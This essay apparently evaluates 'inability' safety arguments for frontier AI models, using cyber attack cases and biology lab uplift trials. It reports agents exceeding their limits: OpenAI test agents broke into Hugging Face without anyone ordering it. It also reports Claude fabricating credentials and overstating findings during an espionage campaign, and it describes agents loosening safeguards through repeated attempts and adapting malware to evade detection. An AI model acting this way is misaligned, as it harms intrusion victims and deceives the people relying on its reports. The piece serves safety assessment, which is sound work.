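The best defence of an inability argument is that others can test it. If a developer claims that a model can't pass a set of proxy tasks, anyone with access can try to make it pass, and a convincing success refutes the claim. Arguments that a model could do harm but won't are much harder to test because, as Clymer and colleagues note, dangerous behaviour might appear only in response to rare inputs that no evaluator tries.

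They accordingly rate tests of dangerous capability as very practical and able to give strong confidence, but hard to extend to more powerful systems. A model that could do half of all intellectual work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. For weak models, the argument can be close to conclusive. GPT-2, for example, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever prompts or tools people give it.

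Most models fall somewhere in between, and for them the argument is much stronger when the margin of safety is wide. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing models on parts of a harmful task and on easier versions of it, and recording how far they get. A model that can't exploit even a simple, known flaw is further from danger than one that fails only at the last step of a long attack, though both score zero on the complete task. Tracking these partial scores over time also shows how quickly the margin is shrinking.

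An argument that a model is safe because it fails at a task only requires the failure to last until the next review, so the poor record of claims about fundamental limits does not decisively refute it. It can rest on the claim that a particular model, given the best available tools and a stated number of attempts, will not be able to do the task before a certain date. That is much more modest than claiming that language models never will. Letter counting shows that even the modest claim can be wrong, since GPT-4o could already pass the test when researchers let it reason first. The mistake there was in the elicitation, so a shorter review period would not have helped.

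Goemans and colleagues also suggest attaching a probability to each claim in a safety case instead of treating it as true. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six steps, and they are independent, it can be only 74% sure that all six hold. A mistaken step may not lead to a catastrophe, since the model may still lack the ability to cause one or nobody may try to misuse it. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and an argument with a 26% chance of containing a mistake can't establish a figure that low without safeguards or other evidence.

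## Two tests of the argument: cyber attacks and biological weapons

In two fields, people have argued that language models' errors limit serious harm, and enough time has passed to see what followed. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that fabricated results were still an obstacle to fully autonomous cyber attacks. In a trial in the summer of 2025, researchers found that language models gave beginners little measurable help in a biology laboratory. Unlike a cyber attack, which can take place entirely on computers, making a biological weapon requires someone to do physical work.

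### Fabricated credentials in a real campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to a shorter account by Anthropic.

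Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Fortune (2025) restated this more strongly, saying such an attack was still likely "a pipe dream, at least for now".

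The obstacle was modest even at the time. A false claim to have a working password is easy to expose, because the password fails. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The errors took up some of the attackers' time and attention, but some intrusions still succeeded. Anthropic doesn't report how many others failed because of the errors.

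### A simulated network with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a model can get without such help. It built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

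The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their results would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Both versions had the same name, so a developer that repeated its safety tests only for new models would have missed the change.

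A pass-or-fail score would have given little warning, since Opus 4.6 would have received a zero after getting halfway through the network. The seven failed attempts by the first version of Mythos Preview were also far from hopeless. They averaged about

$$\frac{10 \times 22 - 3 \times 32}{7} \approx 18$$

steps. This is a case where recording partial progress, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, would have shown how thin the margin was.

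AISI made its networks easier to attack than many real ones. They had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked common defensive software, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to gain. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. AISI says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

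The test also doesn't show whether the fabrications stopped, because AISI counted completed steps, not false claims. Mythos Preview may still have invented results, but if it did, it must have recovered from them in the successful attempts. That is plausible in a setting where a wrong password fails at once, and it means that full autonomy did not require the model to stop fabricating results.

#### Faster doubling

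AISI also estimates time horizons for a set of narrower cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80%. In November 2025, it put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

If a harmful task was two doublings away, the November estimate implied that a model would remain safe for 16 months, and the February estimate a little over 9. Given the capabilities of the two new models, even the shorter period then looked too long.

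These estimates are less reliable for the longest tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did too once AISI lifted a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, imposed to keep results comparable. (On The Last Ones, models could use up to 100 million tokens, and their performance was still rising at that limit.) Tasks that models always solve can no longer be used to argue that models are incapable, whatever the exact doubling time.

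### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its upcoming model Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

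A model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence includes a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

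These results cover hardened software, which AISI's networks did not include, but they do not show how well Astra would do against a security team looking for it. They also come from Astra's developer, OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to present its model as powerful. However, the label obliged OpenAI to delay parts of the release and restrict access, which reduces its incentive to exaggerate.

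OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra can't do the harm, so it relies on safeguards. When testers tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user tried ten times and each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Much therefore depends on the other safeguards, including limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities and separate programs that look for misuse.

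### What happened outside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so even before the company had a model it classed as Critical, agents could carry out a real intrusion that no person had ordered.

Criminals and spies copied the methods of GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the same methods in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations. One criminal had AI agents do nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

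A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents changed the malware and tried again until the products no longer detected it. This resembles the refinement loops that raised scores on ARC-AGI, because the agents get a clear signal after each attempt. It is also some evidence that agents can succeed against defended targets, at least where the defence consists of recognising known malware.

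People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data in these operations. The errors Anthropic had described may be the reason, or the attackers may have wanted to make those decisions themselves. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. They also involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos line.

The obstacle to fully autonomous cyber attacks lasted about five months, counting to the first complete run through AISI's network, or eight, counting to the break-in at Hugging Face. It may still partly prevent such attacks on a well-defended network that people are monitoring. But it never kept out attackers who were willing to take a few minutes to check the AI's work.

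### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, models were already beating specialists on written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the research organisation METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to carry out successful experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with them. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from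 its genetic sequence.

The models were the leading ones of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to the participants in early August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The researchers had access to versions without the usual safety filters, so refusals by those filters don't explain the result.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had made assumptions about this to plan the size of the trial, and a separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted it.

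| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded. The forecasters had expected language models to more than double the success rate. They overestimated the models' effect, unlike those who underestimated progress on MATH.

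With only nine successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this one would have detected the effect about 36% of the time. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information from the data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a moderate reduction, no change, or more than a doubling.

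Other measures point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, the task where the models seemed to help most, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The people with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

Earlier laboratory trials were too small to provide much evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 8 participants, which found no evidence of a benefit from AI, and one with 10, in which the group with AI tended to do better.

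### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models' own mistakes were a large part of the problem. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is learned by doing and hard to put into words, protects against misuse. If that were the explanation, better models would make little difference.

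They looked at a task in which participants had to choose, before starting the laboratory work, which of the supplied pieces of DNA to combine and by what method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, and their notebooks showed that some then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

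The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56). At that rate, about 25 people would have succeeded if all 60 had made the right choices, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks that participants had to complete.

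Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. So at least part of the obstacle was the kind of error that has often disappeared in newer models. But correct advice does not guarantee a successful experiment, and their analysis did not test any new participants in a laboratory.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn to measure out liquids or follow a routine procedure within weeks, but working out why an experiment has failed in a new way takes years of experience. Jia et al. see this kind of troubleshooting as a real barrier but warn against relying on the simpler skills as one.

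The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without language models managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. But after eight weeks, fewer than one in ten people in each group had completed all three core tasks. Even if each basic skill is easy to learn, getting a long series of them right is evidently much harder.

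### Thresholds without a new trial

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2, though it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

Treating CB-1 as reached doesn't contradict the trial. Anthropic was judging newer models, and it may sensibly require safeguards before anyone has shown that beginners can succeed in a laboratory. For CB-2, however, the company still cites a limit on what its models can do. This is its own judgement, which no public laboratory trial has tested.

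As of November 2026, no laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a smaller exercise in which participants had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3. Nobody tried the plans out. Reflection acknowledges that such a test leaves out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials. The company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

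The break-in at Hugging Face also has no known biological counterpart. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining the materials for one or releasing a pathogen. This is weak evidence of safety, since such events would be rare and people would try to hide them.

In biology, a trial with only nine successes suggests that the brake held for beginners using the models of summer 2025. Whether it has held in the 15 months since is unknown, but newer models give corrected advice, which is a reason to expect that it has weakened.

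### Why physical work is different

Models of about the same age helped beginners far more on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biological problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The laboratory estimate was 1.42, and even its upper end, 2.62, is well below the computer result. The two estimates measure different things on different tasks, so their exact ratio means little.

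Repetition is one likely reason. GTG-1002 had Claude send thousands of requests, often several per second, and many of them gave an answer at once. In the laboratory trial, cells needed days to grow, and participants could wait up to 24 hours to learn whether they had assembled a piece of DNA correctly. The earlier example of an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt allowed for 50 tries. If each attempt took a week, the same person would manage only eight in the eight weeks of the trial, and the chance of at least one success would fall from 92% to

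$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

An attacker with more time could keep trying, so slow feedback delays success more than it prevents it.

Materials are another obstacle. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks, predicts that AI tools will make it easier to alter existing viruses but will not let anyone produce a virus without essential supplies. The trial did not test this obstacle, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, the equipment and the materials. Its participants therefore had an easier job than a real attacker would, as the models did on AISI's undefended networks. Failure under easy conditions suggests that harder conditions would also bring failure, so the laboratory result is slightly stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. The success on the simulated network is weaker evidence because real conditions would be harder.

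In other respects the trial was harder than real life. Participants couldn't study at home or ask an experienced person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. They also got only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those in the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

Robots could take over some of the manual lab work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. This helps only people with access to such a robot, and assembling DNA is only one step in a long process. Liquid-handling robots are also much simpler to direct than general-purpose ones. In Robots' Last Exam, no model completed any of the 16 jobs with a general-purpose robot.
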